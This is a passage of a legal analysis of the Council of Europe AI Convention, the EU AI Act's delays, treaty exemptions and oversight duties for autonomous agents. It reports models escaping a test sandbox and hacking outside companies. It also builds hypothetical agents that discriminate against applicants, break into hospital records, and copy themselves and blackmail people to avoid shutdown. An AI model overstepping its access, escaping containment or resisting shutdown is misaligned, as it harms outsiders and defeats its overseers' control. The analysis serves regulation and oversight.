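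The code is also optional. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the AI Office another way it complies.

### When the duties apply, and who enforces them

The EU's promise depends on when the Act's duties start, and the EU has changed those dates since making that promise. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the member states' representative committed them to the agreed text by letter on 13 May 2026. Two days later, the EU ratified the Convention and named the AI Act as its means of applying the treaty.

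The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules had been due to start six days later. Leaseurope (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) lists human oversight among the postponed requirements. COBALT (2026) reports that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed in the same way and has applied since 2 August 2026.

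| AI Act rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power to fine general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
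| High-risk AI embedded in products | 2 August 2028 |

If the Convention entered into force in April 2027, the EU would owe other parties duties on oversight and documentation at least eight months before the AI Act imposed them on most high-risk private systems. In the meantime, it could point to EU data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions and the use of health data, and to discrimination law, which protects pregnant applicants. For the hiring agent, these laws might well be enough to establish that someone had acted unlawfully, but they would not ensure that anyone had built the agent so that a recruiter could supervise it.

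The postponement also shows how much the EU can change its implementation of the treaty without amending its declaration. The declaration refers to the AI Act without mentioning dates, so the EU did not have to notify the Secretary General that the human oversight rules would start sixteen months late. A party that had written specific safeguards into its declaration could not change them without such notice.

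National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so there is little practice to show how strictly it will interpret the loss-of-control duties. National enforcement also started slowly, as many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities.

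Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the other changes in the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that the Office also supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both. This would suit autonomous agents because one regulator could examine the agent and its underlying model together. A national authority that examined only the hiring agent might struggle to find out why it had searched for pregnancies.

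### The signatories that have declared nothing

Of the 18 signatories without a declaration in October 2026, eight have a strong reason to copy the AI Act. Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the European Economic Area, while Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia are candidates for EU membership. They could easily make a declaration like the EU's, though Ukraine, also a candidate, did not. Countries outside the EU with larger AI industries are freer to choose their approach.

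**The United Kingdom** has no general AI statute. Since a 2023 white paper, it has relied on existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their fields. Its Equality Act would protect the pregnant applicants, and its data protection law gives people some safeguards against significant automated decisions. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but mostly with the developers' agreement. If the government ratified now, it could plausibly present all this as "other appropriate measures". Its treatment of the internal agent would be the weakest part, because no British regulator has a general power to inspect a developer's unreleased models for loss of control.

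A British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but the government has put international principles first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

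The Compact would address highly autonomous AI more directly than the Convention does, and the G20 includes China. But the Compact is still a proposal, and joining it would not fulfil any duty under Article 3. Britain could use the Compact's terms as its declared measures if it wrote them into domestic law or binding conditions for companies. A regulator could not enforce an international statement of principles against a developer.

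**Switzerland** has gone further in planning ratification. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, ordered a bill to implement the Convention, with measures on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. It wanted to change the law sector by sector where possible and to add non-binding measures, such as industry agreements and company declarations. For private companies, the plan looks more like "other appropriate measures" than full application of the Convention. The bill has yet to go to public consultation, so it is still unsettled whether the binding rules will cover private employers and AI developers, or mainly government offices, leaving companies to the voluntary measures.

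**Japan** passed an AI promotion act in 2025. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the act contains no penalties for ignoring that guidance. Japan's official guidelines for business are also voluntary, as is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI produced by the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan led. Japan could declare these, together with its binding data protection law, as other measures. The government could then examine what the hiring agent had done, but the AI act itself would give it little power to make the retailer or the developer change it.

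**Canada**'s proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada now relies on privacy law, federal and provincial human rights law, and a voluntary 2023 code in which companies that develop advanced generative AI promise to test their systems and keep them under human oversight. A retailer's hiring agent would normally fall under a provincial human rights code. Canada could therefore make a better case that it meets the duty on discrimination than on agents that escape their developers' control.

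**The United States** has federal laws against discrimination in hiring, including discrimination based on pregnancy or disability, and a consumer protection agency that can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Several leading developers have also made voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul a larger group promised to define the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. There is no penalty for breaking these promises, and a company could drop them before the government ratifies the convention.

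California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report certain serious incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models used only inside the company. The United States could cite the law in a declaration as one measure against the risks of internal agents, but one state's law cannot show that the country as a whole has addressed those risks. The incident-reporting duty also probably would not cover the copied hospital records, since nobody was killed or injured.

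## Which AI activities are exempt?

A government would have no obligations under the Convention for activities outside its scope, whichever method it declares. Article 3 exempts national security, national defence, and some research and development. The security and defence exemptions matter mainly for companies that sell to governments. The research exemption matters more for highly autonomous AI, because developers usually use their most capable systems internally first, and the treaty doesn't make clear whether such use still counts as research.

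### National security

Article 3(2) does not require a party to apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though a party could still choose to hold its intelligence services to the treaty. The European Commission (2025) slightly overstates this exemption when its proposal for EU ratification describes these activities as excluded from the Convention's scope.

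Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report applies the exemption to any type of entity that carries out the activity. A company that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence agency would be as exempt as the agency, although Article 3(1)(a) would normally cover the company as a contractor.

The exemption comes with an "understanding" that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The drafters add that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. States with the relevant treaty obligations must already meet these conditions. A person the agency wrongly flagged could still rely on them, but not on the Convention's safeguards, such as documentation that would help contest the decision.

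Neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report defines national security, but the drafters say the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting it. Under that limit, a government could not exempt everything its leading laboratory does by arguing that staying ahead of rival states in AI is a security interest. Training a model to sell to accountants, for example, does not become a security activity merely because the government wants the laboratory on its territory. Ordinary police work also stays in scope, unless national security is at stake.

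### Defence, and companies with military customers

The defence exemption in Article 3(4) has no conditions. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the Convention. The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They note that other international law still covers military AI.

Many AI systems are "dual-use", meaning they have both military and civilian uses. Suppose a company sells the same model to a defence ministry for planning operations and to hospitals for deciding which patients to admit first. Paragraph 32 keeps dual-use systems in scope insofar as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security, so the hospital version would be covered. The drafters did not repeat this rule for defence, but the same reasoning should hold, because admitting patients is not a defence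 matter even if a defence ministry buys the same model. If the ministry lent its version to the police to watch ordinary demonstrations, that use would normally be in scope too.

The exemption is harder to apply to work that serves both customers, such as training the model, which the company did only once. Since the exemption covers work only insofar as it serves the security purpose, the training should stay in scope to the extent that it affects the hospitals' product.

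Suppose next that army testers find that the model hides its mistakes during long tasks. The Convention would not cover their tests, but the government would still have to address the risk to patients, because the hospitals are using a model with the same fault. Secrecy rules might stop the army from warning the health regulator, and the Convention has no procedure for that situation, but the government could not treat the fault as purely a defence matter just because the army found it.

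### The research exemption

Article 3(3) exempts "research and development activities regarding artificial intelligence systems not yet made available for use". The exemption does not extend to testing or similar activities that a developer carries out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (A test presumably need not threaten all of these at once, since the drafters write "or" when they paraphrase the same phrase in paragraph 25.)

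An exemption of this kind is reasonable, because a university group that trains a small model to study how it learns should not need a complaints procedure. But the wording best fits a company that develops a product, tests it and then releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that much AI regulation has borrowed the same assumptions from product law, namely that development ends before use begins and that the risks come from customers' use.

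The largest developers now use their models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to reporting the risks of this practice, describes weeks or months of internal use before a possible release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary updated in 2026, collects examples from the companies' own documents. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially" before deployment. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same six months with GPT-4 as a period of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A research exemption is difficult to apply because the same period can be both internal use and research.

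Anthropic made an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model available to staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before publishing the model's system card. According to an extract from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company came to use the model quite broadly, often with more access and less human supervision than earlier models. The company had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during the use that followed. An exemption that lasted until release would therefore have covered the weeks when the company was first learning how the model could go wrong.

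AI companies may never release some of their models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was using "Model 2" heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate over whether to keep future models internal permanently.

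Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half had expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth had expected them to release such models. The sample is small, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep these models internal. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that preparing a public release takes staff away from building the next model, and that the leading company may come to value its research lead more than the extra sales.

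### Does a company's own use count?

The internal agent copied a hospital's patient records during an overnight job. Whether the research exemption applies depends first on whether the system had already been "made available for use" when only the laboratory's own engineers could run it.

The laboratory could argue that it had not. In paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters list "supply/making the systems available for use" as one stage of the AI lifecycle, separate from deployment and operation. By pairing the phrase with supply, they seem to have had in mind one party providing a system to another. The EU's AI Act, which the drafters took into account, expressly covers supply "for own use", and they could have borrowed those words if they had wanted the same result. (Even under the Act, Pistillo considers it an open question how far the law covers internal use.)

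The hospital's patients have a better argument from the wording. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) refers to systems available "for use", without adding "by the public" or "on the market", and the equally authentic French text has no such limit. An agent that engineers can set to work every evening is available for use in the ordinary sense. The list in paragraph 15 also helps the patients more than it first appears to, because a company can hardly deploy and operate a system that is not yet available for use.

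Article 16 also supports the patients' position. It calls for testing, where appropriate, before systems become available for "first use". If only customers' use counted, a company's staff could rely on a system every day for a year before its "first" use. The treaty's purpose supports the patients too, because the drafters meant the treaty to cover the whole lifecycle of AI systems, and an exemption should not defeat that aim.

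People in the industry use the words the same way. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview as "made available for internal use". Pistillo defines internal deployment as making a system available within the organisation that developed it, as do Kwon and Casper. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. This evidence makes the laboratory's reading look less natural, but it does not settle what the Convention means, particularly as Article 3(3) does not use the word "deploy".

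The patients' reading needs a limit. Developers have to run a model to develop it, so if any employee's access made a system available, the exemption would cover almost nothing. A sensible test would be why the company is running the system. Engineers who run it to study its behavior are still doing research on it, while those who run it to get other work done are using it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That was research in mathematics, and it would be odd to call it research and development "regarding" Claude.

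Companies often experiment with a model while also relying on it in their work. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass from experiment to everyday reliance without any clear moment of deployment. California's law on advanced AI has the same problem because it refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. A government applying the Convention would have to choose a threshold, such as the number of staff using the system or its level of access to outside networks.

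On this test, the laboratory had made its agent available for use. The overnight job was part of the agent's operation, and it was the agent that broke into the hospital. The laboratory could still argue that the job was research on the next model, which nobody was using yet. But if work on an unreleased system exempted every tool involved, a developer could take any agent outside the treaty by assigning it to AI research.

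A released model can raise the same question. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions limited to unreleased models, because companies also use publicly available models for sensitive internal work. The internal version may have wider access or fewer safety filters. A laboratory might call that version a separate system that is not yet available. This would be hard to defend if the laboratory had only switched off some filters, but easier if it had retrained the model.

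The parties could settle these questions in the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on interpretation. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly hoped the Conference would adopt a "dynamic interpretation". Until the treaty is in force, governments can adopt either reading, and those with large AI industries have a reason to prefer the laboratory's reading.

### When testing brings the treaty back in

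Even if the laboratory won the argument about availability, it could still lose the exemption under the exception for testing and similar activities, which depends on how the developer carries out the work. The exemption would probably have applied if the engineers had run the agent on an isolated computer with invented medical records. But they gave it a way to reach other people's systems and left it unsupervised overnight. The exception requires only a "potential" to interfere with human rights, so the treaty could have applied before the agent found the hospital, whatever the engineers intended.

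"Similar activities" should include running an unreleased system where it can affect outsiders. That would cover the overnight job, though the laboratory might argue that the job was neither a test nor anything similar. Otherwise the Convention would cover a risky experiment with the agent but not ordinary work that is riskier.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that one of the models was unreleased. According to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, the agents had first escaped from the isolated environment, or "sandbox", that OpenAI had built for the test. Running a test in a sandbox therefore does not show that the test is harmless unless the sandbox is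 strong enough to hold the particular system being tested.

Members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal tests, one of them with an unreleased model.

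Breaking into a company's computers can interfere with human rights because many companies hold private information about customers or staff. A particular break-in may not, for example if the intruder finds only source code, but a system that can enter one network without permission can probably enter others. Tests with agents of this kind would usually meet the Convention's standard if the agents had a realistic route to the internet.

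Because of the exception, the exemption removes little testing from the treaty. Article 3(1) already limits the Convention to AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so harmless tests would be outside it anyway. The exemption has more effect on design, data collection and training, which can be harmful without resembling a test. For example, a laboratory that gathered people's private photographs to train an unreleased model might avoid the Convention's duties while doing so, although privacy law could still apply.

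Governments would find it difficult to use the exception to prevent harm. They would need to know which companies were running risky tests, and usually only the companies know this. Customers and outside researchers can report problems with a public product, but an internal system has neither. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish their authority over a system, and need authority to obtain that information. Anthropic itself did not know about the three break-ins when they happened. A party could avoid the circular problem with a general rule, such as requiring developers to notify a regulator before they connect an unreleased agent to outside networks.

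### What changes on release

The research exemption ends when the system becomes available for use. The Explanatory Report says in paragraph 34 that systems resulting from exempt research would then need "in principle" to comply with the Convention, including in their design and development. A developer that expects to sell its system would be wise to document its training data and tests from the start, since they would be hard to reconstruct later.

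This could help the hospital's patients if the laboratory kept the agent secret but trained its next model on the stolen records and released that model. The Convention would then cover the collection of the records as part of the released model's development. The same reasoning could apply to data that an internal system such as Model 2 generates to train a later product, though the Convention would cover only that part of the internal system's work.

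Release may come too late to protect anyone, however. The agent had already copied the patients' records, and years could pass before a product release made the treaty relevant. If the laboratory released neither the agent nor anything built with it, paragraph 34 would never apply. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident was never intended for the public. For such a model, "not yet made available" either creates a permanent exemption or was never meant to apply. A permanent exemption would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's purpose, which is another reason to count a company's own use.

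If a developer's own use of a system does not count as making it available, developers that keep their strongest systems internal also benefit most from the exemption. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Patel would require a company to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Under that rule, the models that developers used for AI research would already be available on either reading of Article 3(3). However, the rule would not remove the risks of earlier testing, and some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous when it is used to build the next one.

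### What the exemptions leave in place

None of the exemptions suspends a state's obligations under other human rights treaties. The drafters also expect exempt research to follow domestic law and the recognised ethical standards of science.

Article 13 is one of two provisions of the Convention that still apply to exempt research. Under it, parties are "called upon" to enable, as appropriate, controlled environments where developers can build and test AI under the supervision of public authorities. Supervised testing would suit the internal agent well, because officials could check its connections before the engineers left for the night. But "called upon" is weak language for a treaty, and the article does not require companies to use such an environment.

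Under Article 25(2), which is firmer, Parties "shall, as appropriate" exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. If a government learned that an unreleased AI agent had broken into a hospital's computer systems, it would have good reason to warn other Parties, since their hospitals may use the same software. But it could share only what it knew, and the article does not require laboratories to tell their governments anything. Article 3 also exempts defence matters from this exchange, so a government that discovered the same weakness in a military project would have no duty under the Convention to share it.

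## What would the Convention's duties require for a highly autonomous system?

A government that has ratified the Convention and promised, as Norway has, to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies would owe the full set of duties for the hiring agent, the laboratory's internal agent and the escaped trading agent. This assumes that no exemption applies and that the harm arose from an "activity within the lifecycle" of an AI system. In each case, the agent took the harmful step without instructions from anyone.

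### Does a system's own conduct count?

The adopted text does not define "activity". On a narrow reading, activities are what people and companies do, such as training, selling or deploying a model. Article 3(1)(b) favours this reading, because it covers activities "by private actors", and software is not a private actor. On a wider reading, activities include what an agent does, because its actions are part of its operation. Paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists operation and monitoring as a stage of the lifecycle, and the drafters explain in paragraph 14 that the word "within" was not meant to limit the concept.

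Usually a government would not need to choose between these readings. Article 9 requires accountability for adverse impacts "resulting from" lifecycle activities, and its wording does not require intent. The retailer ran the hiring agent, which is a lifecycle activity under either reading, and the pregnant applicants lost their chance of a job as a result.

But the treaty does not explain how direct the link must be. National courts would probably apply their own rules on causation and fault, under which a company can often escape liability for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen. A developer might argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous agent will do. If courts routinely accepted that argument, the government would struggle to show that it had ensured accountability.

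The developer designed and supplied the hiring agent, and the retailer deployed and operated it. For the internal agent, the laboratory did all of these things itself.

The trading agent is the hardest case. Its developer has shut down the original and nobody directs the copies, so it is doubtful that any private actor is operating them. The safest basis for applying the Convention is what the developer did earlier. If the developer gave the agent the means to rent servers and never tested whether the agent would copy itself, the blackmail results from the developer's design and testing. The developer may also have continuing duties, because retirement is the last stage on the drafters' list of lifecycle stages, and a developer has arguably not retired a system whose copies are still running.

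The government could also look at the companies that rent out the servers. Lifecycle activities count whichever actor carries them out, and a host helps keep the agent running. Treating every hosting contract as an AI activity would be a stretch, but less of a stretch once the host knows the agent is on its servers. A duty on the host could matter more than any duty on the developer, because the host can switch the copies off.

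Article 16(3) gives some further support, because it requires measures that seek to ensure that adverse impacts "of artificial intelligence systems" are adequately addressed and does not mention who is running the system. Article 3 confines the whole treaty to lifecycle activities, but it would be odd if the lifecycle ended when people lost control. Article 5(1) fits the trading agent much less well, because it concerns AI systems that are "used" to undermine democratic institutions, which implies a user. If the copies flooded a court with forged documents to delay an order against them, nobody would be using them for that purpose.

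### How firm the duties are

Most of these articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, but they differ in what the measures must achieve.

| Article | Subject | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Consistency with human rights obligations | "ensure" |
| 5 | Democratic institutions and public debate | "seek to ensure", "seek to protect" |
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "respect" |
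| 8 | Transparency and oversight | "ensure", tailored to context and risk |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | "ensure" |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | "with a view to ensuring" |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | "ensure" |
| 12 | Reliability | "as appropriate", "promote" |
| 13 | Supervised testing environments | "called upon" |
| 15(1) | Safeguards for people affected | "ensure", if the impact on rights is significant |
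| 16 | Managing risks and impacts | measures "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate" |

Articles 10 and 11 cover the rights at stake in the hiring and hospital cases, but they mostly refer back to existing discrimination and privacy law. Paragraph 75 of the Explanatory Report recognises that bias can emerge as a system learns by itself. Whether anyone has to prevent an agent from causing such harm depends more on the articles on oversight, accountability, reliability and risk.

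### Oversight and accountability

Article 8 requires "adequate" oversight, and the drafters give the "varying degrees of autonomy" of AI systems as one reason. The oversight measures listed in paragraph 63 range widely, from supervisory authorities, audits, certification and the continuous monitoring of developing capabilities to ethical guidelines and awareness programmes. A government could therefore choose measures that would do little about an agent working overnight. But Article 8 requires measures tailored to the risk, so the government would have to explain why its choice was adequate.

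Paragraph 65 addresses the problem more directly. It encourages, but does not require, parties to ensure that companies design, develop and use AI systems in a way that allows effective and reliable oversight, including by humans. For the hiring agent, this could mean giving the recruiter a list of everyone the agent rejected, with its reasons. For the internal agent, it could mean an alarm that wakes an engineer when the agent tries to enter an outside network.

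Paragraph 64 suggests protecting employees from retaliation when they report misconduct. The drafters present this as one option "in some cases", but it may be among the most useful for internal systems, because the laboratory's engineers might be the only people who knew that the agent had unsupervised access to the internet.

Transparency also has a technical limit because, as the drafters accept in paragraph 61, even a system's designers often cannot reconstruct exactly how it reached a result. A company could still record which websites the hiring agent visited, what it copied and whom it rejected. An investigator could establish from those records that the agent had used information about pregnancy, even if nobody could fully explain why.

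Under Article 9, the people and organisations responsible for AI activities must be answerable for the harm those activities cause. Paragraph 68 of the Explanatory Report says responsibilities should be clear, so that an investigator can connect a harmful step to "specific individuals or entities". It makes more sense to read this as a requirement to settle in advance who answers for what an agent does than as a requirement to find the person who decided to reject the pregnant applicants, since no person did. The paragraph also discusses attributing responsibility "in an appropriate manner" among public and private organisations, which fits this reading. It also suggests that a government could not comply by making the agent liable and leaving the companies out.

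Paragraph 66 mentions civil and criminal liability and specific obligations on operators as possible methods. A government could make the retailer liable for the agent's discrimination whether or not the retailer was careless, and let it recover some of the cost from the developer. The Convention would permit such strict liability but would not require it. A weaker rule might satisfy the wording, as long as it did not let the two companies blame each other and the agent.

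Legal responsibility would not help the trading agent's victims if nobody could trace the copies to their developer. A government could require developers to keep records that let investigators recognise their systems, or require server companies to check who their customers are. Neither measure appears in the Convention, but either could help a government meet Article 9.

Paragraph 70 extends accountability to the period before any harm by requiring those responsible for AI systems to consider the potential risks and act to prevent them. A laboratory that never considered what its agent might do overnight would fail to meet this requirement, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

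### Constraints the system cannot override

Article 15(1) requires effective safeguards, under the applicable law, for people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The most specific guidance on autonomous systems is in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, which concerns systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. For these systems, the safeguards should include, for instance, human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to its human operator. The people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

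Telling the hiring agent not to look at social media would probably not be enough, because an agent can misread or disregard an instruction. Removing its web access, or routing its requests through separate software that blocks social media sites, would be safer because neither depends on the agent following an instruction.

This kind of constraint works only while the agent stays where its developer put it. Once the trading agent had copied itself to another server, any limits on the original server no longer applied to the copy. The copy would have kept any limits that the developer had trained into the model, but those are harder to verify. A government that took paragraph 103 seriously would therefore have to pay particular attention to whether an agent could copy itself, obtain passwords or buy computing power.

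A requirement that a system "cannot" get around its constraints is also hard to meet, as the escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandbox showed. No developer can prove that a very capable system will never get around them, so a regulator would probably have to ask for strong evidence instead, such as tests in which independent experts try to make the agent break out. The regulator could also require stronger constraints as systems became more capable.

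There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the paragraph. It qualifies its advice with "for instance" and "where appropriate", and under paragraph 101 each party decides whether a system's impact is significant enough for Article 15 to apply. The safeguards also assume a decision about a person. The hiring agent plainly makes such decisions. The internal agent's choice to copy patient records should count too, because it affects the patients' rights, but the laboratory could object that the agent was improving a model, not deciding anything about the patients.

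Article 12, on reliability, adds less. It requires parties to promote reliability "as appropriate", which could include quality and security requirements throughout the lifecycle. The drafters want AI systems to be "secure and safe by design", which would support limits on the internal agent's network access. But an agent can be reliable in the ordinary sense and still do harm. For example, the hiring agent might consistently fill forty vacancies on time by discriminating.

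### The risk cycle in Article 16

Article 16 sets out a process for managing risk. A government can carry out part of it by sorting systems into risk categories, and can require companies to do the rest. Applied to one system, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Before the system is in use, identify the risks it poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, considering its context and intended use.
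2. Assess how severe and how probable the harm is. The drafters add its duration and whether anyone can reverse it.
3. Where appropriate, consider the views of people whose rights it may affect.
4. Prevent or reduce the risks, and test the system before first use where appropriate.
5. Monitor the system for new risks and actual harm.
6. Address any harm, and use what it reveals to revise the earlier steps.
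7. Repeat the process throughout the lifecycle, with new tests where appropriate after significant modifications.

The company must document the risks, the impacts and how it manages them. Under paragraph 109, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system, and the documentation may include public reports of harm.

An autonomous agent's intended use is a poor guide to its risk. The laboratory intended its agent to improve a model, and the trading agent was meant to trade. A list of the risks of improving models might never mention hospitals. In both cases the danger came from the means the agent chose, so a company that assessed only the purpose could conclude in good faith that the risk was low.

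But Article 16(2) requires parties only to take "due account" of intended use, and it mentions context separately. The internal agent's context includes its internet access, its ability to exploit security weaknesses and the lack of monitoring. A competent assessment could have identified the danger to other people's computer systems without predicting which system the agent would enter.

The requirements for monitoring and repeated assessment also make up for much of what the first assessment might miss. The Convention leaves open how often a company must repeat the process. An annual review might suit software that scores loan applications the same way all year, but the internal agent did its damage in one night. A system that can take thousands of steps between risk committee meetings would need monitoring that is largely automatic and able to stop it.

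The meaning of "significantly modified" is also unclear. A new version of the underlying model would normally count. So should a change that gives the agent a bank account or access to email, even if the model stays the same. The wording does not specify who must make the modification, so it could include changes an agent makes to itself. If the internal agent rewrote its own instructions, the laboratory would have to detect the change before it could retest the agent. A rule that stopped the agent from making such changes without approval would be more practical.

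Testing before first use is valuable, but some dangers appear only in wider use, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Article 16 is better suited to such dangers than approval at the point of sale, because its duty to assess and monitor continues while the system is in use.

### The duty to consider a ban

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or "other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides what to do about those uses, so it could consider a ban, decide against one and still comply.

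Paragraph 112 of the Convention's Explanatory Report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks and to examine whether other measures could reduce the risk. It also recommends public consultation and regular review, so that a government can lift a ban if safeguards improve.

The duty in Article 16(4) to consider bans covers only "certain uses" of AI. A government might consider banning the use of autonomous agents to reject job applicants without human review, or to carry out cyber operations on networks without their owners' consent. A ban on building a system that people might be unable to control would be harder to fit under this duty, since training a model is not normally a use of it. The Convention would not prevent such a ban, but Article 16(4) would not oblige a government to consider one.

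A ban on uses would also not stop the trading agent's copies, because they have no user to obey it. It would help earlier, for example by preventing companies from giving agents both money and unrestricted access to rented servers.

### HUDERIA: the Council of Europe's assessment method

Article 16 does not specify how to carry out an assessment, but the Council of Europe has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing the risks and impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a more detailed set of questions and examples in February 2026.

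HUDERIA has no legal force. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as stand-alone guidance that is neither an aid to interpreting the Convention nor a means of implementing it. However, the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), which announced a training programme, says that HUDERIA "supports the implementation" of the treaty. A government could use HUDERIA to help meet Article 16, but a company's completed assessment would not prove that the government had complied.

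The method has four parts, and users can change their order or leave some out:

- **Context-based risk analysis**, known as COBRA, in which a team describes the system, looks for risk factors, maps possible harms and decides how much further work is needed.
- **Stakeholder engagement**, in which the team consults people the system may affect.
- **Risk and impact assessment**, in which it examines how each harm could occur and how serious and probable it is.
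- **A mitigation plan**, which sets out what to do about each harm and who is responsible.

Severity has three components: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility. At the end of the first part of HUDERIA, the team considers "zero questions", which help to decide whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether an existing process could solve the problem better. The team then reviews its work throughout the system's life.

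Trials of HUDERIA have so far been small. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried it on products including a video analytics platform, a fitness app and a tool that fills out doctors' reports. Each company worked with a mentor with legal expertise. In August 2025, the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI testing programme. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, reports that participants wanted basic training in human rights and more concrete examples to help them judge severity. Leslie helped to develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. Their account is favourable but gives no example of a harm that the assessments prevented.

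A team that applied COBRA to a tool for predicting diabetes had a more mixed experience. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports that the framework provided a useful legal structure, but that the sample answers the team generated with AI to save time did not amount to a thorough assessment without considerable human work. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) helps to explain why. Language models regularly performed poorly at identifying the human rights issue in a situation, and mistakes at that stage affected everything that followed. The paper criticises HUDERIA for having no empirical basis for judging whether a model can reason about the rights involved. This gap is serious for autonomous agents because a company might use a model to assess an agent built on the same model, and both might fail to flag a search for information about applicants' pregnancies as a problem.

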